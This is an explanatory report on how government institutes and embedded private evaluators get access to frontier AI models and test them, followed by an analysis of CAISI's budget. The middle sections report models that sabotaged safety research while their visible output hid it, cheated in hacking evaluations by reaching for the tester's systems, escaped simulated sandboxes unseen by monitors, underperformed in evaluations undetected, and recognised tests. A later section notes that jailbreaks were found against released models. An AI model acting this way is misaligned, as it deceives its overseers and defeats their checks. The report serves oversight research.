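Evaluators need no agreement to test open-weight models. UK AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Testing a closed model therefore also gives early warning of capabilities that may appear within a year in models anyone can download, train and run.

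### The American record

CAISI has published less about its access. In September 2025, OpenAI credited it with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. UK AISI and its American counterpart also jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released in late 2024. In 2026, they jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

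Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the system cards of two 2026 releases. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and known risks. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI.

CAISI may have found problems that were not made public, because developers decide what goes into a system card and the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments in June. CAISI also appears to have tested Mythos days before the government restricted the model under export controls, though Transformer concluded that CAISI's work had little influence on that decision. Outsiders cannot tell from this record whether CAISI had weaker access than UK AISI, did less with that access, or did similar work that nobody published.

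### Why testers need to read the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often show customers only a summary or none of it. In April 2026, UK AISI compared this reasoning with what models told users in tests of whether the models would sabotage safety research. It looked at cases where a model had already reasoned about sabotage and was continuing with it. Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning and visible output disagreed in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester who saw only the output would have taken much of this sabotage for ordinary work. UK AISI doesn't know what caused the difference between the models.

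Transcripts that include the reasoning also help testers catch cheating, which UK AISI found in all of its hacking evaluations. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model cheated by running code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert. UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor that looks for cheating may miss some.

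However, visible reasoning is becoming less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published on 2 December 2026, draws on its pre-deployment tests. A monitor here is usually another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and tries to stop harm. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

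The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that UK AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can do without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in normal use.

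In a separate experiment, UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. It refused 64% of the time, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs, which is the more useful figure for judging what this model usually does when asked. The 45% is more useful for judging the risk from a model that does try to escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

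Developers have reported similar trends. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This is a problem for a government institute, which wants to be able to trust a low score on a dangerous task. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网.

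### When the model suspects a test

In 96% of runs in one pre-deployment test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model may have recognised the test. However, a model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual.

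Reading a model's reasoning can show an institute that good test results are weak evidence. Suppose an institute runs a test 100 times and the model does nothing harmful. With queries alone, the institute can report 100 good results. If it can also read the reasoning, it might find that in 96 runs the model considered that it might be in a test, which leaves only four where it did not. A model that misbehaves in 30% of ordinary situations would still behave well in all four about a quarter of the time, since 0.7⁴ is 0.24. Those four may also be unusual in some other way. The institute would still need a more realistic test or different evidence, but with queries alone it wouldn't know that.

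A model can also be aware that it is being tested without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for this awareness in the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript of an automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. These figures cannot be compared with UK AISI's 96% because the tests and definitions differ.

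cheema's complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An outside evaluator with access to the internals could try to measure it. One without that access depends on what the developer chooses to measure and publish. The 2024 argument had mostly been that queries find too few problems. The later tests add that good behaviour under queries may be partly a response to the test itself, in which case running more of the same queries won't help.

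### Voluntary agreements

The access behind most of these findings depended on developers' consent. UK AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. In October it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on frontier developers.

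UK AISI has no power to stop a developer from releasing a model without submitting it for testing. Anthropic did this for the first time with Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. UK AISI had paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident, and the news came in early September, during the pause, but the timing doesn't show that the pause was the reason. UK AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release, so the omission did not end the relationship.

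CAISI made agreements in 2026 to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements and gave no explanation, Transformer reported. The removal made it harder for outsiders to find out what access the agreements granted, though it doesn't mean they ended. CAISI also has an agreement with UK AISI to share research and testing, so one institute's access could partly make up for gaps in the other's.

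Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models, added a second American route to model access. A model that passes the order's classified benchmark for hacking ability becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government may ask participating developers for up to 30 days of access. The Federation of American Scientists explains that this access comes before the developer first releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners may get a model before the public does, so the government could see it well over 30 days before general release. The order sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

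The programme gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Developers may still find it hard to refuse a voluntary test, because the same government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. A developer could reasonably expect refusal to make such treatment more likely.

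The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems, has a key role in the programme. In August a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA can compare a model with real attackers' methods, which few civilian testers could do.

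The White House finished the programme's testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If the framework does prevent sharing, UK AISI could lose early access to American models even if their developers wanted to grant it.

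In September, companies signed a White House accord on what the administration calls superintelligence. They pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them.

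### The European power to demand access

The European Union's AI Office does not have to rely on voluntary cooperation, because the Commission can fine a developer that fails to provide access. The AI Act mentions APIs and source code as means of access. The Commission may also request any access that the developer's own employees have, so in principle its power extends to every level of access.

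The power may work slowly, because the Commission prefers to try dialogue first and began in August with requests for information. Each exchange takes time, and a dispute over a demand could take much longer. The Act applies to developers that place models on the European market, so it is less clear how far the Commission's power extends to unreleased models. For the hospital test, a voluntary agreement signed months earlier would probably give testers access sooner than a legal demand.

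The power to compel access is more useful when a developer has something to hide or no longer wants to cooperate. It also changes what a developer risks by refusing UK AISI or CAISI, since a company that sells in Europe may have to open the same model to the AI Office later. But a legal right to the same access as an employee is of little use to an office without people who know what to look for.

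### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, private evaluators got deeper access than any government institute has publicly described. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners have legal powers and banks cannot end the arrangement.

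On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. No outsider could settle that question by querying a model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a person-year. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic.

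METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's internal version of a capability index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, or it may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Even with this access, METR couldn't tell which explanation was right.

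METR's access let it disagree with Anthropic. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It cannot veto a report, and METR kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than redacting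 without notice because readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but outsiders still cannot check the reasoning that relies on it.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, whereas at Anthropic METR has broad access and other evaluators have less. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if the finding concerns a model that is about to go on sale. Having four assessors means more people examine the company, though a narrow scope may keep each from following a problem into another assessor's area.

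Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. A government institute could rerun a hacking test on the next model, but it couldn't rerun METR's eleven weeks of work, because findings from interviews and internal records are hard to reproduce.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers give three main reasons for holding back: theft of the weights, trade secrets and launch dates.

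The strongest objection to handing over weights is the risk of theft. A thief could run the model without filters, train away its refusals and keep it for good, and each additional organisation with a copy is another target. But most kinds of access don't require a copy. Developers can show the model's reasoning, provide a version without safeguards or run training jobs for an institute while the weights stay on their own machines. Evaluators can even study a model's internals on the developer's premises, as METR did. Casper and colleagues had already proposed technical, physical and legal protections of this kind in 2024.

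A model version without safeguards is dangerous even if the weights stay with the developer, since anyone who took over a tester's account could use it. UK AISI's record gives developers some reason to worry. In April 2026, before the July incident, it reported that an agent inside a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its response to the incident. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, added monitoring while tests run and changed how it designs them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped, and by the end of September UK AISI could resume most of its testing. The incident supports strict conditions on access to such versions, but it is a weak argument for refusing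 access. UK AISI could fix the test environment, and without testing, a dangerous tendency may first appear in use.

Trade secrets justify limits on publication more than limits on what an evaluator sees. Anthropic cites computing and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly. A competitor could learn from that information, and could use a model's full reasoning to train its own model. Thousands of employees at the large developers already work with such secrets under contract, and an institute's staff can accept similar duties. Secrecy is harder to reconcile with public scrutiny, as the redactions in METR's report show. Letting cleared outsiders check the unredacted evidence would reduce this conflict, though the public would then have to trust two closed groups.

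Delaying a launch by a month for testing can lose a developer customers to a competitor, particularly under a voluntary scheme that the competitor has not joined. Developers can reduce the delay by giving testers an earlier snapshot, then having them repeat only the most important tests on the final model. This works least well when late training has changed the model a great deal, which is also when an independent test would be most valuable. Delay is a weak objection to the other kinds of access, because showing testers the model's reasoning from the first day doesn't add to the delay.

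## Budget estimates for staff and money

An evaluator with good access to a model still has to pay people to use it. In spring 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that a "limited" version of the American centre, then still called CAISI, would need $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million. CAISI had about $15 million.

The limited centre would write baseline standards and run its core tests on new American and foreign models for critical risks such as hacking and help with biological weapons. The equipped centre would carry out all of CAISI's tasks in the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, for preparing the country for new AI abilities. It would run more kinds of tests more often, work closely with the intelligence agencies, and help set up a system for companies to report AI-enabled attacks.

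Congress had provided up to $10 million of the $15 million for fiscal 2026, the US budget year that ended on 30 September 2026. The other $5 million was temporary. It was half of a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies, and IFP spreads that loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026 only.

### How IFP reached $84 million

IFP sorted CAISI's tasks into four workstreams and estimated how many people each would need. It assumed that every employee would earn $195,200, the top General Schedule salary in Washington in 2025. It then multiplied that salary by 1.8 to cover benefits, facilities and overheads, for a total of about $350,000 per employee. The multiplier comes from NIST's 2025 accounts, in which internal operations, excluding grants and outside contracts, cost 1.78 times as much as salaries.

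IFP added leadership and support staff, at one for every six to ten technical staff, a ratio it took from bodies such as UK AISI and METR. It then added 10% for other overheads. On top of that base it put 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. For a centre with *N* employees, the yearly budget is therefore

*N* × $195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18,

or about $456,000 per employee. A budget of $84 million implies about 184 employees, and $26 million implies 57.

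The costs of the four workstreams in the table below are IFP's own figures. The others are calculated from the percentages in its report and may differ slightly from the breakdown in the spreadsheet published with it.

| Part of the equipped centre | Cost per year | Staff (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
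| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support (derived) | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overheads (derived) | $6.5 million | |
| Contracts and grants (derived) | $7.1 million | |
| Computing (derived) | $5.7 million | |
| **Total** | **$84 million** | **184** |

The cost of each of the four workstreams is almost exactly that of a whole number of employees, so these figures probably include only staff costs. The total would cover 36 support staff in addition to the 148 people in the workstreams, or about one for every four. IFP's stated ratios would give only 15 to 25 support staff and a total of $74 million to $79 million. IFP may have applied the ratio separately to several support teams, and it does describe the total as "up to $84M".

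The extra 10% for overheads is also questionable. NIST's internal operations presumably already include rent, equipment and administration, so the model may count some of these costs twice. Without the 10%, the equipped centre would cost about $76 million.

IFP's figure of $456,000 per employee looks reasonable against official figures. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16.05 million and 34 new positions for AI, or about $472,000 per position. NIST expects those positions to provide only 25 full-time years of work in the first year, which comes to $642,000 per full-time year. The comparison is rough because some of the money will pay for things other than staff, but it gives no sign that IFP overstated the cost per employee.

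### Which assumptions matter most

Because IFP calculates nearly everything as a multiple of staff costs, 10% more employees add $8.4 million to the total, while 10% more computing adds less than $0.6 million. The next table changes one assumption at a time, and all its totals are derived.

| Change to the equipped centre | New total |
|---|---|
| Pay 50% higher, other costs per employee unchanged | $107 million |
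| Pay 50% higher, other costs per employee rising in step | $126 million |
| Twice as many people monitoring AI and running tests | $102 million |
| Computing at 16% of the base | $90 million |
| Computing at 50% of the base | $114 million |

IFP used one salary, $195,200, for all staff, which it admits overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. The figure is the General Schedule maximum, but IFP calls it a midpoint for technical staff and expects to pay senior people more under special hiring powers. If the centre had to pay 50% more to recruit, the total would rise by at least $23 million. Pay caps might instead leave posts empty, which would reduce both the centre's spending and the work it could do.

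Testing twice as often would probably require fewer than 39 extra people, because some of the staff in that workstream study foreign AI and work with intelligence agencies. But it would require more computing than IFP's model allows for. The model ties computing to headcount, so it adds only $1.2 million of computing for 39 new employees, whereas twice as many runs would cost up to twice as much, or another $5.7 million.

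### Is 8% enough for computing?

$5.7 million is plenty for the kind of testing UK AISI has published. At UK AISI's average cost per run, it would pay for the earlier worked example of 78 hacking tasks more than 700 times. If every attempt instead used a billion tokens, it would cover testing for between 6 and 36 models, or two at the higher token price in the one itemised bill.

The centre could plausibly test 30 models in a year, since Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI, recently ran about that many on a chemistry benchmark it made with the centre. Testing 30 models with a billion tokens per attempt could cost $28 million at the upper end of the example's price range. That is 39% of IFP's base instead of 8%, and would bring the total to about $106 million. If only eight of the 78 tasks needed such long runs, the bill would be at most about $3 million, which would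 fit within the budget and leave some room for elicitation and tests in other subjects.

The 8% is therefore defensible as long as very long runs remain rare, but the number of tokens models can use productively has been growing quickly. The computing needed for a thorough test could rise tenfold in a few years, while pay is unlikely to. A fixed percentage does not account for this risk, and a public body that must agree its budget more than a year ahead has little chance to correct it. Developers could help by giving the centre free tokens, as Anthropic did for METR, but the centre would then depend on them for the size of its tests as well as for access.

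IFP's computing budget also looks small compared with that of a more ambitious proposed centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even the lowest set-up estimate is 27 times IFP's annual computing budget. Most of the difference is probably due to the centres' different work, since only a centre that holds the weights of unreleased models needs a high-security computing facility.

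### Tests that wear out

For the largest workstream, developing evaluations and standards, IFP expects that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". This is the most doubtful assumption in IFP's model. If it holds, the centre could hire most of its engineers early and later move them from building tests to running them.

METR's trouble keeping its tasks long enough suggests otherwise, at least for software, and hacking tests may become too easy just as fast. If the centre built a set of hacking tasks whose longest was 16 times as long as any that current models can complete, models could complete the longest task after four doublings in the length they can complete. UK AISI estimates that each doubling takes 4.7 months, so this would take about 19 months.

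If the tests stop being useful this quickly, the centre can't reassign the staff who build them. Suppose IFP meant half of the 70 people in the workstream to move from building tests to running them. Keeping those 35 where they are and hiring 35 others to run the tests would add about $16 million a year.

Some tests should last longer. A check for political propaganda in a Chinese model remains useful even as models become able to work for longer. Models also still have some room to improve on specialist question sets. The best models answered about 67% of questions correctly on DualChem, Scale's chemistry benchmark, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem's 600 questions are unpublished, so developers can't easily train models on the answers.

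DualChem also supports IFP's decision to leave part of the work to outsiders. The centre chose chemistry, Scale supplied much of the capacity to build the test, and experts selected the questions. Even with this help, the partnership took 20 months to publish its first benchmark, from its announcement in February 2025 to October 2026. By UK AISI's estimate, the hacking tasks that models could complete became about 19 times as long over a period of that length.

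### Advocates and their task list

IFP has a reason to prefer a high estimate because it wants CAISI to have more money. In April 2026 it signed a letter asking House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, organised the letter, and the software industry's trade association and several universities also signed it. However, IFP published its assumptions and a spreadsheet that lets critics change them, and some of its choices lower the total. For example, it assigns few staff to general capability tests because industry already does them well.

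IFP checked its staffing estimates by talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and comparing its numbers with those of bodies such as UK AISI. This is sensible, but it weakens IFP's later remark that an $84 million centre would be on par with its peers, because an estimate guided by a peer's staffing will tend to be close to that peer's budget.

The choice of tasks probably affects the estimate more than any bias in the prices. IFP costed the AI Action Plan's recommendations, which have no legal force. They include hackathons, international standards and work with industry, which may be worth paying for but do little to help a hospital decide whether to believe a test result. Only two of the four workstreams, with $38.3 million in staff costs, involve developing and running tests. If support staff and other costs shrink in proportion, a centre with only those two workstreams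 would cost about $62 million. Testing alone would cost less, since the two workstreams also cover writing standards and studying AI in other countries.

The estimate also assumes that other departments will help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers at no cost to CAISI. If the Energy Department or Homeland Security has no experts to spare, CAISI will have to hire its own or do without.

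### The $850 million comparison

IFP also argues that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. IFP doesn't give the totals behind this figure, and the obvious ones produce a much smaller number. UK AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, or about £1 in every £20,000 of Britain's roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending. The same share of the roughly $7 trillion US federal budget is about $350 million.

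An estimate of $850 million with the same federal budget would require a British total of about £540 billion. That is close to what British departments spend on day-to-day services, which excludes most welfare payments and debt interest. If IFP used that total, the two budgets aren't comparable, because the $7 trillion includes both. IFP may instead have assumed a much larger institute, with about £160 million a year. Unless the British total IFP used is known, $350 million is the safer figure.

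Even a correct comparison would be weak evidence of how much money CAISI needs. Running a hacking test on a given model uses the same number of tokens in Washington as in London, and a country with five times the budget doesn't need five times as many testers. The comparison is better evidence of how much each government cares about the work. IFP is right on that narrower point by either calculation, since $350 million is still more than 20 times what CAISI had.

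### What the White House and Congress have proposed

The White House has asked for about a third of IFP's higher figure. Its request for fiscal 2027 would bring CAISI's budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would go to evaluating American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would go to research on frontier models and to publishing evaluations of them, which the administration has since stopped. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation of the request, gave CAISI's new total as $28 million, probably because it included a $0.9 million inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work.

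The request is close to IFP's estimate for a limited centre, but IFP notes that officials prepared it before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. The request would also shrink the rest of NIST. AI is the only area of NIST's laboratory research that would grow, while biotechnology would keep its 150 positions but lose about a third of its funding. CAISI may need the biotechnology staff's help when it tests models for biological dangers.

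Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, less than the White House requested. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations act. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 in June.

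Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want the funding level to endanger the bill's progress.

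Transformer gives a more procedural explanation, based on two people familiar with the discussions. Under a House rule, a bill may not authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. For CAISI the ceiling was $20 million, which the bill had already reached. Transformer reports that the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which conflicts with Roll Call's account of the session. The two accounts agree on the outcome, and a ceiling would explain why the committee voted for $20 million even though its chairman and the bill's sponsor both wanted more.

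The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too. Staff account for more than three quarters of the cost in IFP's model, so a tight cap could prevent the centre from using a larger budget from Congress.

At a hearing in July, Obernolte again said that the centre would need close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" but did not name an amount, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A draft of a wider AI bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also includes the $100 million figure. Obernolte has said that the right amount is unknown, so his figure is better read as a judgement of scale than as confirmation of IFP's estimate.

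IFP's cost per employee gives a rough idea of what each amount would buy. The staff and computing figures are derived.

| Budget | Per year | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available in fiscal 2026 | $15 million | 33 | $1.0 million |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 44 | $1.4 million |
| IFP's limited centre | $26 million | 57 | $1.8 million |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 | $1.8 million |
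| IFP's equipped centre | $84 million | 184 | $5.7 million |
| Obernolte's figure | $100 million | 219 | $6.8 million |

### Money from elsewhere in government

The administration could give the centre more money without waiting for Congress. IFP's main suggestion is to move money within NIST's research account, which it puts at about $1.1 billion, with roughly 70% of it flexible. The account may have less room. Gates and Szakal show $843.9 million for NIST's laboratories in fiscal 2026, excluding projects chosen by members of Congress, and the White House request would cut this to $729.2 million. Raising the centre's budget from $27 million to $84 million would take about 8% of the laboratories' reduced budget.

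The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for a secure computing room, but it is a poor way to pay recurring salaries. Other agencies could buy tests from the centre or lend it staff, although IFP doesn't think such measures would be enough even for the limited version. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including fellowships for technical experts. If AI developers donated, the centre would have to show that their money didn't affect its findings.

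### Where the 2027 budget stands

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but in November the House and Senate were still far from agreeing on a budget for NIST. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) had sent its bill to the full House in May. According to the committee's Democrats, the bill provides $725 million for NIST's research, excluding members' own projects, which is slightly less than the White House wanted. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version only on 12 November, and that text was still a draft.

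The Senate bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, more than the $854 million requested, but the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* has no separate figure for CAISSI. NIST's total is a poor guide to the centre's share. For fiscal 2026, Congress set that share in a statement accompanying the law. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement as reserving at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of that for the centre, which is a maximum with no guaranteed minimum.

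Last year's act became law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the budget year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). This year's act also seems to be late. According to a headline on the committee's website, the House sent the president a bill to avert an October shutdown, which suggests that a stopgap law is keeping agencies open. Stopgap laws usually hold spending at the previous year's rate and bar agencies from starting new programmes. CAISSI would then have about $10 million a year, plus anything left over from the loan. At IFP's prices, $10 million pays for 22 people.

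## How the existing institutes compare

UK AISI has five to nine times as much money as CAISI, depending on the budget year and on whether the American figure includes temporary funds. It also has about three times the staff and publishes far more. Funding may explain part of the difference in output, but a bigger budget would not have prevented two setbacks in 2026, when CAISI lost two directors and the administration stopped it from publishing its test results.

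### Money, staff and computing

Britain has planned its institute's budget up to 2030. UK AISI's parent department, DSIT (2025), allotted it £66 million for the financial year that ended in March 2026 and £60 million for each of the next four. The AI Security Institute's website still gives last year's figure of £66 million a year. DSIT describes the planned funding as enough to maintain current operations, though inflation will reduce what a flat £60 million can buy. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If UK AISI received this in equal parts over the three years from April 2027, it would have £100 million a year.

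In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported a much larger figure of £360 million in government money backing the institute. This cannot be an annual budget, because it is six times what DSIT planned for the year. The budgets from April 2025 to March 2030 total £306 million, and the other £54 million may be earlier spending, since UK AISI opened in November 2023. The £240 million planned for the four years from April 2026 plus the £120 million promised in October also equals £360 million, but this must be a coincidence if the government had not settled on the extra money by May.

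Published comparisons with the American budget differ too. In July, Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and in November ABC News put CAISSI's at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Both ratios are reasonable. At the exchange rate in The New York Times' article, about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times the $15 million CAISI had with its temporary loan. This year's £60 million is $80 million, or eight times the $10 million from Congress.

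| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £60 million planned for 2026/27 (about $80 million); £66 million in 2025/26 | Up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026, plus $5 million from a loan | No comparable figure |
| Technical staff | Over 100 (2026) | Probably about 30 (July 2026, derived) | No comparable figure |
| Computing | Priority access to a public programme worth over £1.5 billion (2026) | About $1 million a year at IFP's 8% (derived) | No comparable figure |
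| Published tests | Regular reports on American and Chinese models, up to December 2026 | DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026; halt to publication in June 2026 | Sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026 |

The AI Office is hard to compare with the other two because it enforces a law, so many of its duties are legal. It has also put some of its testing out to tender. Even a precise budget or headcount would therefore be a poor guide to how much testing it can do. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also formed institutes similar to Britain's, according to The New York Times.

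The American staff figure is an estimate. Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. If Transformer used a figure of 100 for UK AISI, CAISI had at most 33 people, which is also the number that $15 million pays for at IFP's prices. But the British count is uncertain. UK AISI reports over 100 technical staff and also has policy and operations teams, while The New York Times gives roughly 100 employees in total. If Transformer counted everyone at UK AISI, CAISI may have had more than 33 people.

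UK AISI has almost six times the money and about three times the people, so it has nearly twice as much to spend per person. Some of this money goes to people outside the institute through research grants, for which UK AISI has more than £15 million.

The £1.5 billion for computing is the value of a national programme that UK AISI shares with other users. It isn't part of the institute's budget, and the figure is a poor guide to how much computing the institute uses. Access to a supercomputer is unlikely to explain why developers credit UK AISI with more findings, since tests of unreleased commercial models mostly run on the developers' own chips.

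### What the system cards contain

Transformer bases its contrast between the two institutes partly on the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, which credit only UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities. These are mainly jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do things its safeguards should block.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. The card has four sections on UK AISI's work, covering the model's hacking ability, the strength of the safeguards, the model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and how easily its reasoning can be monitored. No section heading mentions CAISI, although one refers to unnamed "additional external testers".

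Within a few hours, UK AISI's testers found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole attack. They described these as interim results from a compressed testing window, and were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

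UK AISI also tested Mythos 5's hacking ability without those safeguards. The model completed the attack on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It never finished "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic defences, although it reached step 21 of 23. UK AISI said higher token limits would probably have improved these results, so even the better-funded institute may have understated what the model could do.

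OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has three sections on UK AISI's work, covering alignment, monitoring and safeguards. According to a summary by the security vendor Penligent, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch. A universal jailbreak unblocks most or all requests of a certain kind, so an attacker doesn't need a new trick for each one. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

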